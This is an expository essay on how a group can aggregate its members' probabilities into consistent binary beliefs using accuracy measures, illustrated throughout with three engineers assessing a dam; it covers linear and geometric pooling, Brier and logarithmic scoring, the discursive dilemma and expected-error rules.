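# Judging Group Beliefs by Accuracy: Distance from the Truth and Expected Inaccuracy under a Pooled Credence

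## From several people's probabilities to one set of group beliefs

Courts, expert panels and political parties often have to state what they take to be true, although their members hold opinions of varying strength. Social epistemologists, who study how people form beliefs together, ask how such a group should turn its members' probabilities into a single set of beliefs. One family of answers is based on accuracy, measured by how far each set of beliefs the group might adopt is from the truth. Since nobody in the group knows the truth, on these accounts the group should adopt the set with the smallest average distance, using its own probabilities as the weights.

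Turning several people's probabilities into one set of yes-or-no beliefs is a fairly new research topic. Statisticians and philosophers had long studied how to merge several probability assignments into one and, separately, how to merge several lists of yes-or-no judgments into one. Wang (2022) proposed studying the mixed case in *Aggregating Credences into a Belief*.

Taking probabilities from the members preserves information, while stating the group's conclusions as plain beliefs has practical advantages. A juror who is 60 per cent sure and a juror who is 99 per cent sure may both say "yes", and a procedure that uses only their answers loses the difference. But a criminal jury must return "guilty" or "not guilty", not a probability. A political party whose programme contradicts itself is criticised for it, much as a person would be. Wang contrasts a scientific assessment written for policymakers,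 where probabilities are useful, with the position a government later announces to the public, which has to be plain to be understood. In *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, Wang and Kim (2023) similarly hold that degrees of belief are the better report where the matter has objective chances, and that plain statements are the better conclusion where the conclusion guides action.

These considerations apply to typical cases, and Wang concedes that there are exceptions. Some collections of people are not agents. If a pollster wants to summarise what South Korean women in their thirties think, an average of their degrees of belief is enough, and nobody needs a plain group belief. The case for plain group beliefs is strongest where the group acts or is held responsible as a body. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, mention company boards and union executives, whose liability may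 depend on what the board or the executive thought.

### Worlds, credences and beliefs

Suppose three engineers have inspected a dam and must report on whether its wall is cracked (proposition A) and whether it leaks (proposition B). A *world* is one possible combination of answers to all the questions being considered. Here there are four worlds: cracked and leaking, cracked but not leaking, leaking but not cracked, and neither.

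We can identify each proposition with the set of worlds where it is true. The engineers also consider the proposition "if A then B", read as the material conditional, which is false only in the world with a crack and no leak. Since n worlds yield 2ⁿ propositions, four worlds yield sixteen.

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences here obey the rules of probability, so the credences in the worlds add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the worlds where it is true. An engineer who gives 0.6 to "cracked and leaking" and 0.3 to "cracked but not leaking" must give 0.9 to "cracked".

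A *binary belief* is all-or-nothing, so the group either believes that the wall is cracked or does not. Not believing A is weaker than believing not-A, because a group can also believe neither, in which case it *suspends* judgment on A. A panel that publishes nothing about the leak has suspended judgment on B.

Two requirements link the group's beliefs to one another. *Consistency* requires that they all be true together in at least one world, and *deductive closure* requires that the group also believe whatever follows from its beliefs taken together. If the engineers announce that the wall is cracked, and that if it is cracked the dam leaks, closure commits them to announcing that the dam leaks, which any reader of their report would conclude anyway.

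The group's *belief core* is the set of worlds in which all of its beliefs are true. With finitely many worlds, a group that meets both requirements believes exactly the propositions that are true throughout its core. If the core consists of the two worlds with a crack, the group believes A and suspends judgment on B. If it contains only the world with a crack and no leak, the group believes A and not-B, and therefore denies "if A then B". Choosing a consistent and closed set of beliefs is thus equivalent to choosing a non-empty set of worlds. The dam example has fifteen such sets, and the group believes more propositions when the core is smaller.

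### The three engineers

The engineers' credences in the three propositions appear below, followed by their credences in the four worlds. The numbers come from Wang, who used them in a different story.

| | A | If A then B | B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Engineer 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
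| Engineer 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each engineer's credences in the three propositions determine their credences in the four worlds. For Engineer 1, the conditional is false only in the world with a crack and no leak, so that world has credence 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The two worlds with a crack have 0.9 between them, which leaves 0.6 for "A and B". B also has a total credence of 0.6, so "B without A" gets 0, and the world with neither gets the remaining 0.1. The same steps give the other two rows. All three engineers give credence 0 to a leak without a crack.

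Suppose the group uses a *threshold rule* and believes every proposition with an average credence of at least 0.6. It then believes A (0.7), "if A then B" (0.6) and not-B (0.7). But A and "if A then B" together entail B, which contradicts not-B. The group's beliefs are therefore inconsistent, even though each engineer's credences are coherent and so are the averages. The group couldn't detect this by comparing its beliefs two at a time, because any two of the three are compatible.

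Weighting the engineers unequally does not always help. If Engineer 1 gets half of the total weight and each colleague gets a quarter, the averages become 0.75 for A, 0.625 for the conditional and 0.375 for B, so all three offending beliefs still pass.

A stricter threshold removes the contradiction but has drawbacks. At a threshold of 0.65, the group drops the conditional and keeps A and not-B. These two entail "A without B", which has a credence of only 0.4, so the group does not believe it and closure fails. Above 0.7, the beliefs are both consistent and closed, but the group believes only what has an average credence of 1, namely that there is no leak without a crack. It suspends judgment on all three propositions it was asked to judge.

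### Two older puzzles

A similar problem arises in voting. Suppose each engineer first accepts every proposition to which they give a credence above one half and rejects the rest. Engineer 1 accepts all three propositions. Engineer 2 accepts that the wall is cracked and rejects the other two. Engineer 3 accepts only the conditional, which is consistent because the conditional is true whenever the wall is sound. Each engineer is consistent, but a majority accepts A, a majority accepts "if A then B", and a majority rejects B. This is the *discursive dilemma*, in which majority voting on logically connected questions can produce inconsistent answers from consistent voters.

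The *lottery paradox* arises even for one person. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so someone who believes whatever is at least 99 per cent probable believes of each ticket that it will lose. They also believe that one ticket will win. These beliefs cannot all be true. If the threshold is raised to 0.9999, the paradox recurs in a larger lottery. A threshold of exactly 1 avoids it, but only by ruling out belief in anything uncertain.

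The two puzzles look alike because majority voting is a threshold rule applied to very coarse credences. If we code each "true" vote as a credence of 1 and each "false" vote as a credence of 0, the averages in the engineers' vote are two thirds, two thirds and one third, and majority voting accepts whatever has an average above one half. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* develops the connection in general and analyses the lottery paradox with tools from the theory of voting on connected propositions.

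Wang (2024), in *Aggregating individual credences into collective binary beliefs*, traces the danger to procedures that decide each proposition only from the opinions on that proposition, and several impossibility theorems confirm that the danger is general. Such a procedure does not take into account that A, the conditional and B are connected. One response is to weaken the demands on the beliefs, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg did in 1961 when he dropped the requirement to believe the conjunction of one's beliefs. Another is to keep consistency and closure and choose the whole set of beliefs at once.

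### Pooling the credences

The group still needs a way to choose the whole set at once, and the natural candidate is a two-step method. First the group merges its members' credences into a single probability function, the *pooled credence*. Then it applies a *binarization rule*, any rule that turns a credence into a set of binary beliefs. The threshold rule above is one such rule, and picking the belief core with the lowest expected distance from the truth is another. The order could also be reversed, with each member forming binary beliefs before the group votes. Wang sets that order aside because it discards information too early. In the engineers' vote, Engineer 1's credence of 0.6 in a leak counted as much as 0.99 would have.

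For the first step the literature offers two main formulas. Suppose the group has k members with credences P₁, …, Pₖ, and fixed weights a₁, …, aₖ that are not negative and add up to 1. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted arithmetic average for every proposition X:

P(X) = a₁P₁(X) + a₂P₂(X) + … + aₖPₖ(X)

The bottom row of the table is the linear pool with equal weights. Averaging people's probabilities for a proposition gives the same result as averaging their probabilities for each world and then adding up the averages for the worlds where the proposition is true.

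*Geometric pooling* works on worlds, and it multiplies where linear pooling adds:

P(w) = c · P₁(w)^a₁ · P₂(w)^a₂ · … · Pₖ(w)^aₖ

The factor c is the same for every world w and serves only to make the results add up to 1. The pooled credence in a proposition is then the sum over its worlds. With three equal weights the exponents are one third, so each world gets the cube root of the product of the three credences. For the engineers these roots are 0.229, 0.378, 0 and 0.229. Dividing them by their total, 0.836, gives a geometric pool of roughly 0.274, 0.452, 0 and 0.274. The pooled credences are therefore 0.73 in A, 0.55 in the conditional and 0.27 in B. At a threshold of 0.6 the outright contradiction is gone, but closure still fails, because the group believes A and believes not-B without believing their conjunction.

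Under geometric pooling, a single member who gives a world credence 0 vetoes it for everybody, as long as that member has any weight. If every world were vetoed, there would be nothing left to rescale, which is why Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, admit only members who give every world some positive credence. The engineers break this condition harmlessly, since they all rule out the same world. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that the result also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. If the engineers pool over just "leak" and "no leak", the geometric pool gives a leak credence 0.26 instead of 0.27.

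In return, geometric pooling gives the same result whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose a diver confirms the crack. If the engineers update first, their credences in a leak become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.25, and the linear pool of these is 0.39. If they pool linearly first and then update the pool, they get 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. So with linear pooling, the group's opinion depends on whether the diver calls before or after the meeting, and somebody who controls the timing of the call can exploit that. Geometric pooling gives 0.38 in both cases. Dietrich and List count this in its favour when the members share their information.

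Elkin and Pettigrew are less troubled by the mismatch. Engineer 3 gave the crack only 0.4, while the other two gave it 0.9 and 0.8, so perhaps Engineer 3 should carry less weight once the diver has confirmed it. If we reset the weights in proportion to the credence each engineer had given the crack, the linear pool of the updated opinions is 0.43, and the mismatch disappears.

The choice of formula depends on what pooling is for. Dietrich and List distinguish procedural aims, under which the group's opinion should represent its members fairly, from epistemic aims, under which it should reflect the evidence or track the truth. In their view, linear pooling has a procedural justification but no epistemic one, even when more competent members get more weight. They also think geometric pooling is not always right on epistemic grounds. If several experts have each reached 0.9 from separate private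 evidence, the combined evidence supports a figure above 0.9, but any formula that leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged will return 0.9. For that case they recommend multiplying the credences without taking roots.

### What "accurate" can mean

A group that wants accurate beliefs may want any of three things. Suppose the engineers pool linearly and announce that the wall is cracked.

*Actual accuracy* is closeness to the truth, which here depends only on the announcement and the condition of the wall. If the wall is sound, the announcement is wrong, however careful the inspection was. The engineers want actual accuracy, but they cannot use it to decide what to announce, because they would first need to know whether the wall is sound.

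*Expected accuracy* is closeness to the truth as estimated from the group's own pooled credence. By that estimate, the announcement has a 0.7 chance of being right. The engineers can calculate this without knowing whether the announcement is true, and Wang argues that an agent in that position can do no better than go by such expectations. But the estimate is only as reliable as the credences behind it, and it would still be 0.7 if all three engineers had studied photographs of the wrong dam.

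*Truth-tracking* is a procedure's tendency to produce true beliefs over many cases, so it is not a property of any single announcement. One can assess it by checking results or by deriving it from assumptions about how competent and independent the members are. Suppose panels like this one examined a hundred dams, and each panel arrived at a pooled credence of 0.7 and announced a crack. If later inspection found cracks in only forty of the dams, each announcement had an expected accuracy of 0.7, but the procedure was right only 40% of the time. This can happen even when a rule provably minimises expected inaccuracy, because expected inaccuracy is calculated from the pooled credence, whether or not that credence is well calibrated. The two figures agree when the pooled credences are well calibrated, which means that about seven in ten of the propositions with a pooled credence of 0.7 are true.

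## Scoring a pooled credence against the truth

Expected accuracy is an average over possible outcomes, so to calculate it, the engineers first need a number for how far a credence lies from the truth in each outcome. The two standard scores both measure inaccuracy, so lower is better.

### Two scores for a credence

Let the truth value of a proposition be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The *Brier score* of a credence is the square of its difference from the truth value. A credence of 0.7 that the wall is cracked scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the wall is cracked and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is not. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, scores a set of credences by adding up the squared differences for all the propositions.

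The *logarithmic score* of a credence x is −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. A credence of 0.7 therefore scores 0.36 if the proposition is true and 1.20 if it is false. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. The Brier score for one proposition never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite for someone who gives credence 0 to a truth. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, interpret the logarithmic score through betting. A bettor divides all their money between "yes" and "no" at even odds, in proportion to their credences. With £100 and a credence of 0.8 in "yes", they stake £80 on "yes" and £20 on "no", and finish with £160 if the answer is "yes" or £40 if it is "no". Over a long series of such bets, the bettor with the lowest average logarithmic score ends up with the most money.

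Both scores are *strictly proper*: anyone whose credences obey the probability rules expects those credences to score better than any others. For one proposition and the Brier score, the proof takes a line of algebra. Take someone with credence p who is evaluating a credence of x. By their lights, the score will be (1 − x)² with probability p and x² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

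p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on x, and the square is zero only when x = p, so the expected score is lowest there. An engineer whose credence is 0.7 expects a credence of 0.7 to score 0.21, a credence of 0.5 to score 0.25, and a credence of 1 to score 0.30. The expected logarithmic score is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), which also has its only minimum at x = p.

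Some natural-looking scores are not strictly proper. If inaccuracy were the absolute difference between credence and truth value, the same engineer would expect an inaccuracy of 0.42 from a credence of 0.7 and only 0.30 from a credence of 1, so they would expect to gain accuracy by becoming certain. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, sketches an argument against such scores that goes back to the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose 0.7 is the only reasonable credence on someone's evidence, perhaps because they know that the objective chance is 0.7. If they expected another credence to be at least as accurate, and accuracy were all that mattered, they could switch to it without any new evidence. That would be unreasonable, so under a good score they must expect every other credence to be less accurate. As Pettigrew notes, the argument works only if the evidence singles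 out one credence. If the evidence permits several, switching between them may be harmless.

### What averaging does to the error

The Brier score has an exact relation to linear pooling. Let the members have credences x₁, …, xₖ in a proposition with truth value v, let their weights be a₁, …, aₖ, and let m be the linear pool. Each member's error, xᵢ − v, is the sum of xᵢ − m and m − v. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives

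Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − v)² = (m − v)² + Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − m)² + 2(m − v) Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − m)

where Σ stands for a sum over the members. The last sum is zero, because m is the average of the xᵢ. Rearranging, we get

(m − v)² = Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − v)² − Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − m)²

The pool's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their credences. The figures below are for the three engineers and the proposition A, that the wall is cracked.

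| | Credence in A | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Engineer 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Engineer 3 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Members' average | | 0.137 | 0.537 |
| Linear pool | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The variance of the three credences is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09)/3, or 0.047. If the wall is sound, subtracting this from the engineers' average Brier score of 0.537 gives 0.49, which is the pool's score, 0.7². The variance doesn't depend on whether the wall is cracked, so the engineers can calculate how much lower the pool's score will be than their average before they know the wall's condition. This result is known as the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Pettigrew's 2022 paper uses one of its consequences, that unless all the members agree, the linear pool has a lower Brier score than the members have on average, in every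 world.

The identity guarantees only that the pool does at least as well as the group could expect to do by choosing a spokesperson at random, with chances equal to the weights, which may be a low standard. If the wall is sound, Engineer 3 scores 0.16 and the pool scores 0.49. If it is cracked, the pool does worse than two of the three engineers. The pool can never beat the best member on a single proposition, because its credence lies between the lowest and the highest, but it can do so over several propositions. For example, suppose two walls are both cracked, and one inspector has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in the two cracks while another has 0.5 and 0.9. Each inspector has a total score of 0.26, but their pool has a credence of 0.7 in both cracks and a total score of 0.18.

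Even that gain comes from squaring the errors. If we score by absolute differences, the engineers' average error when the wall is sound is 0.7, the same as the pool's. The identity also doesn't imply that groups should seek disagreement for its own sake. Adding someone with wild opinions raises the variance, but it may raise the average squared error by more.

Geometric pooling has a matching result for the logarithmic score, this time applied to worlds. If w is the actual world, a credence function P scores −ln P(w). Taking logarithms of the geometric pooling formula, with its rescaling factor c, gives

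−ln P(w) = Σ aᵢ(−ln Pᵢ(w)) − ln c

So the pool's score is the members' average score minus ln c. A weighted geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic average with the same weights, so the pooled numbers add up to at most 1 before rescaling. Hence c is at least 1, and ln c is never negative. The engineers' pooled numbers added up to 0.836, so ln c is 0.179. If the wall turns out to be neither cracked nor leaking, the engineers' average score is 1.474 and the geometric pool's is 1.295. The pool's score is 0.179 lower than the average in every world to which all the engineers gave some credence.

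Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, finds a similar pairing when measuring distance between credence functions, with squared distance matched to linear pooling and the Kullback–Leibler divergence to geometric pooling. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) notes that minimising it in one direction yields the geometric pool and in the other the linear pool, so preferring a logarithmic measure does not by itself settle how to pool.

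### Pettigrew's argument for weighted averages

The identity compares the linear pool only with the members' credences. Pettigrew's 2016 argument compares the pool with every other credence the group might adopt, and it has three premises.

1. The epistemic badness of a group's credences is their inaccuracy. All the members measure it by the same score, which is strictly proper, continuous and additive (the score of a credence function is the sum of the scores of its individual credences).
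2. If every member expects credence function Q* to be more accurate than Q, then Q cannot be the group's credence function.
3. A theorem holds for every such score and any members with credences in the same propositions. (I) If Q is not a linear pool of the members' credences, there is a linear pool Q* that every member expects to be less inaccurate than Q. (II) If Q is a linear pool, there is no other Q* that every member expects to be at most as inaccurate as Q.

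It follows that the group's credence function must be a linear pool, with some weights or other.

Suppose only Engineers 1 and 3 are pooling. Both give credence 0.3 to the world with a crack and no leak, though they disagree about other worlds. Every linear pool of their credences also gives that world 0.3, but their equally weighted geometric pool gives it 0.38. If we add up the Brier scores for the four worlds, each engineer expects any credence function to score a fixed amount plus its squared distance from their own credences. For both engineers, that squared distance is 0.135 for the geometric pool and 0.125 for the equally weighted linear pool. Both therefore expect the geometric pool to be less accurate than the linear one.

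The theorem is less restrictive when all three engineers are included. Their geometric pool coincides with a linear pool that gives Engineer 2 about half the weight and the others a quarter each, so by part (II) no alternative looks better to everybody. Pettigrew says explicitly that the argument doesn't determine the weights or even require them to have a natural interpretation.

For the Brier score, the theorem has a geometrical explanation. If the engineers' credence functions are the corners of a triangle, the linear pools are the points of the triangle. For any point outside the triangle, the nearest point of the triangle is closer to all three corners than the outside point is. Part (II) follows from the error-minus-variance identity if we replace the truth value v by any alternative credence y. The members' average squared distance from y is their variance plus (m − y)², so moving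 the group from m to y raises the average, and at least one member must expect y to be less accurate than m. For other scores, Pettigrew's proof relies on similar facts about the associated divergences.

The second premise links what the members expect to what the group should do. Pettigrew defends it by saying that the group's credence function is the members' own summary of their views and has to satisfy only them. If they all judged another summary better, this one could hardly be theirs. Similarly, if three scientists choosing a flood defence share the same goals and each expects one option to work better than another, it would be bizarre to say that as a group they prefer the worse option.

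Unanimity does not always bind a group, though. Suppose three climate scientists have credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in some claim. None of them has a credence of 0.21, yet 0.21 is a permissible credence for the group. So the premise needs a defence other than a general rule that groups must respect whatever their members agree on. Pettigrew adds that such a principle is more controversial for plain beliefs, because in cases like the discursive dilemma, each premise of a plan can have majority support even though every member rejects the plan.

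Even for credences, the premise only rules out options. If the three dam engineers announced a credence of 0.3 in a crack, they would all expect both 0.4 and 0.41 to be more accurate, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over the other. Sarah Moss had earlier derived weighted averages more directly, by having the group minimise a weighted average of its members' expected inaccuracies. Pettigrew objects that this presupposes arithmetic averaging, which is what is in dispute.

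### Objections from independence and updating

Critics of linear pooling point out that it can fail to preserve the members' shared judgment that two events are independent. Suppose one member puts the chance of heads at 0.9 on each of two tosses of a bent coin, another puts it at 0.1, and both treat the tosses as independent. Their credences in two heads are 0.81 and 0.01. The equally weighted linear pool gives 0.5 to heads on each toss but 0.41 to two heads, where independence would require 0.25. Elkin and Wheeler turned this into a betting argument, which Pettigrew reports. A group with these credences would pay £0.41 for a bet that returns £1 on two heads. If it also respected its members' agreement about independence, it would sell the same bet for £0.25 and lose £0.16 however the coin landed.

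Pettigrew replies that having probabilistically independent credences is not the same as judging the tosses independent. Someone might be sure that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9 and think the two equally likely. They know that the tosses don't affect each other, but a first head is evidence of a bias towards heads, so it raises their credence in a second head from 0.5 to 0.82. Their credences are exactly those of the pool. The example shows that the pool's credences can be reasonable, but in their later survey, Elkin and Pettigrew still treat the loss of independence as a more serious defect than linear pooling's trouble with updating.

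This is the same mismatch the engineers met when the diver confirmed the crack. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that, for two members with fixed weights, updating before pooling and updating afterwards can give the same result only if one member has all the weight, both gave the evidence the same credence, or both give the conclusion the same credence once they have the evidence.

Pettigrew keeps linear pooling, and Bayesian updating for both individuals and groups, because accuracy arguments support them. He rejects the assumption that weights stay fixed. The group must instead reset them as in the dam example, scaling each old weight by that member's earlier credence in the evidence. Julia Staffel objects that this can shift the weights far too much. Suppose Ann and Nate are pollsters with equally good records and equal weights. Ann gives 0.8 to a claim, Nate gives it 0.2, and it turns out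 to be true. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.2 after this single result, regardless of their previous records. If Ann then gives 0.9 to another claim and Nate gives it 0.1, the group's credence is 0.74.

Pettigrew answers that one success for Nate can reverse the shift, and that ordinary Bayesians accept shifts just as sudden. Someone who knows that a coin's bias towards heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and who has seen 500 heads and 500 tails, has a credence of 0.5 in each bias. One more head moves their credence in the 0.2 bias to 0.2 and their credence in the 0.8 bias to 0.8. The comparison is only partly convincing, because this person knows that exactly one of the two hypotheses is correct, while nobody supposes that exactly one of two experienced pollsters has the right probabilities for everything. A long record of equal success therefore seems a good reason to keep the pollsters' weights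 steady.

### Evidence that averaging loses

If a group is going to base its expectations on a pooled credence, that credence should reflect what its members have found out, and an average may not. Suppose three inspectors each start with a credence of 0.5 that a valve has failed. Each runs a separate test and moves to 0.7. The tests are independent in the sense that, given whether the valve has failed, the result of one gives no information about the others. Linear pooling returns 0.7, and so does geometric pooling. But each result is 7/3 times as probable if the valve has failed as if it has not, so the three together favour failure by 343 to 27. The credence that fits the combined evidence is

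0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

The mistake also affects the group's estimate of its own accuracy. With a credence of 0.7, the group expects a Brier score of 0.21. Given the combined evidence, the expected score is only 0.12, so the group underestimates its accuracy. It could easily be more accurate still, since a credence of 0.93 would have an expected score of 0.07.

Linear pooling uses only the members' final credences, but the three reports do not determine what the combined credence should be, because that also depends on where the inspectors started. If they had started at 0.3 instead, moving to 0.7 would have taken stronger evidence, and together they should be about 99 per cent sure. If they had started at 0.7, their tests would have provided no evidence either way, and 0.7 would be right.

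The right way to pool reports also depends on how they relate to each other. If all three inspectors read the same gauge, 0.7 is correct, and multiplying the odds would count one reading three times. Dietrich and List had already tied the choice of formula to whether information is shared or private. Tammet and colleagues derive conditions under which particular formulas give exactly the right probability. Averaging is right when each report is based on a different interpretation of the question and only one interpretation applies. If a claim about "Cambridge" has a probability of 0.3 for the English city and 0.8 for the American one, and the two are equally likely to be meant, the pooled probability is 0.55. Multiplying odds is right for well-calibrated reports that start from 0.5 and use independent evidence, so two reports of 0.8 yield 0.94. If the reports share a different starting point,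 the formula needs a correction to avoid counting that starting point more than once.

They also simulated how much worse the wrong formula does, over 100,000 rounds for each setting. With independent evidence, a bettor who averaged two reports would typically have, after 100 rounds, about 1/478 as much money as one who multiplied the odds. But with two possible interpretations, multiplying did worse than answering 0.5 every time. The simulations use fully specified sources, so they measure the effect of using the wrong formula when the right one is known, whereas real groups often don't know which of these situations they are in.

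In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) compare pooling with what a Bayesian would conclude from learning the members' opinions. When everyone starts from the same prior credences, geometric pooling can match the Bayesian answer, but linear pooling cannot under standard assumptions, except in trivial cases.

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that the underlying mistake is pooling credences when the members could pool their evidence. Suppose three executives from marketing, finance and operations each report a 97 per cent probability that their company will break even. If they have largely separate grounds, leaving the group at 97 per cent discards information. But separate evidence doesn't always call for a more extreme credence. Suppose two people each watch 1,000 different draws from an urn, and each sees 100 white balls.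 Both should give about 0.1 to white on the next draw, and so should the group. Multiplying their odds would give about 0.01, which is too low because both sets of draws are evidence about the proportion of white balls and so remain correlated even given the colour of the next ball.

Their alternative is to count each piece of evidence once. Suppose two members of a hiring committee are judging a television developer. One knows of six successful shows and two failures, the other of two successes and six failures. Starting from a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally probable, they estimate the chance of another success at 0.7 and 0.3, which average to 0.5. When they compare lists, they find that two failures appear on both. Together they know of eight successes and six failures, so the group's estimate is (8 + 1)/(14 + 2), or about 0.56. If they then watch three more failures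 together, the estimate falls to 0.47. A group that had reached 0.56 from roughly twice as much evidence would fall only to 0.51, so the credence alone does not determine how far the group should move. Because the method adds up cases, the result is the same whether the members combine their evidence before or after learning something new.

Pettigrew can accept much of this, because the 2016 paper defends linear pooling as a summary of the members' opinions, which it distinguishes from a summary of what they jointly know. For example, two historians might each have found one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Each doubts that the other has succeeded, so both give the theory a low credence. The group's credence should also be low if it summarizes their opinions, even though they have the proof between them. To capture what the members jointly know, Pettigrew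 suggests that they tell each other their credences and update on them before pooling. If the three inspectors do this and know that their tests were independent, each moves to 0.93, and so does the linear pool.

By then the members have already combined the evidence, so averaging adds nothing. When members can't compare notes, Babic and colleagues offer only a range for the combined credence. If two people have equal amounts of evidence about a success rate and both report 0.7, their combined credence could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.82, depending on which observations they have in common. A group that believes whatever is at least 0.6 probable could not tell from the two reports whether to believe that the next attempt will succeed.

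## Counting errors one proposition at a time

Once the engineers have a pooled credence, they need a way to score the plain beliefs they might draw from it. The simplest score gives the group R points for each true belief, subtracts W points for each false one, and gives zero where the group suspends judgment. R and W are positive numbers, and the score of a set of beliefs is the total of these points.

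If a proposition has credence p, the expected value of believing it is

pR − (1 − p)W = p(R + W) − W

Believing a proposition has positive expected value when p is above W/(R + W) and negative expected value when p is below it. At exactly that credence, believing and suspending are equally good. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the group does best by believing every proposition whose credence is above this threshold and suspending on every one whose credence is below it, however the propositions are connected. The ratio of W to R determines the threshold, which is 1/2 if W = R, 2/3 if W = 2R, and 0.9 if W = 9R.

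Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves this result and credits it to Kenny Easwaran, who proved it first. Easwaran wants to replace talk of credences with talk of beliefs, while Dorst wants to reduce beliefs to credences. Carl Hempel in 1962 and Isaac Levi in 1967 had already asked what to believe given the epistemic value of beliefs, but they allowed only certain sets of beliefs, such as deductively closed ones. According to Dorst, closure is the only reason they did not arrive at a threshold rule, and he leaves it out because considerations of accuracy do not support it.

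Dorst also argues that W should be greater than R. If R were greater, someone about to toss a fair coin could expect to gain by believing both that it will land heads and that it will land tails, since one belief must be true. If R = W, believing both is as good as believing neither. Equal values are therefore the limiting case, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### The engineers' errors, world by world

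If R and W are both 1, the threshold is 1/2. The linear pool gives 0.7 to a crack (A), 0.6 to "if A then B" and 0.3 to a leak (B). The engineers should therefore believe A, "if A then B" and not-B, the same contradictory set they reached earlier with a threshold of 0.6.

If the group answers all three questions, its score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, or 3 minus twice the number of errors. Maximising the expected score therefore means minimising the expected number of errors. The number of questions on which two sets of answers differ is their *Hamming distance*, so the group is minimising its expected Hamming distance from the true answers. The table gives the number of errors in each world for the contradictory set and for the four consistent ways of answering all three questions, with the pooled credence in each world in brackets.

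| Answers | A and B (0.3) | A without B (0.4) | B without A (0) | Neither (0.3) | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if A then B, not-B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A, if A then B, B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| A, not-(if A then B), not-B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| not-A, if A then B, B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| not-A, if A then B, not-B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

A contradictory set contains at least one error in every world. The first set contains exactly one in each world that the engineers consider possible, so its expected number of errors is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. The best consistent set has a 0.4 chance of containing no errors and a 0.6 chance of containing two, so its expected number is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. It also includes the denial of "if A then B", which has a credence of only 0.4. A group that cared only about its chance of making no errors would still prefer the consistent set,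 because the contradictory set always contains one.

The same totals can be calculated directly from the pooled credences. The three answers in the contradictory set have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of being wrong, which add up to 1.0. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* defines a "Hamming rule" for single credence functions in this way. The rule codes belief as 1 and non-belief as 0, adds up the absolute differences between these numbers and the credences, and picks a consistent set with the smallest total.

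Suspending judgment counts as half an error, since a score of 0 is midway between 1 and −1. If the engineers drop the conditional and keep only A and not-B, their beliefs are consistent and the expected number of errors is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. But A and not-B entail that the conditional is false, so closure requires the engineers to believe that too, which raises the total to 1.2. Consistency therefore adds 0.1 to the expected number of errors, and closure adds another 0.1.

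The trouble also depends on which questions the group counts. Suppose the third question had been whether the wall is cracked *and* the dam leaks, a conjunction with a pooled credence of 0.3. With the same credences and threshold as before, the group would then believe A, not-B and not-(A and B), a consistent set with 0.9 expected errors.

### Different stakes and holistic scores

Some mistakes may be worse than others. Dorst lets the gain and the loss vary with the proposition and the context, and uses this to explain how people talk about their beliefs. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If someone asks who will win, "I think Steve will" is a natural answer, although Steve will probably lose. On Dorst's account, the question lowers the loss from a wrong guess about the winner. If the gain is 1, the threshold for belief falls below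 Steve's 0.48 chance of winning when the loss is less than about 0.92.

The engineers could adjust their stakes in a similar way. If denying the conditional scored +2 when right and −1 when wrong, its threshold would be 1/3, and they could believe the denial with a credence of 0.4. Dorst's constraints on the stakes would then put the threshold for the conditional above 2/3, so they would not believe both. This produces the consistent set with 1.2 expected errors, but only because the stakes suit these particular credences. Dorst acknowledges that some assignment of thresholds fits any set of beliefs, and replies that the priorities of the inquiry have to determine the stakes. If they do, the stakes stay the same when the credences change, and new credences can produce the contradiction again.

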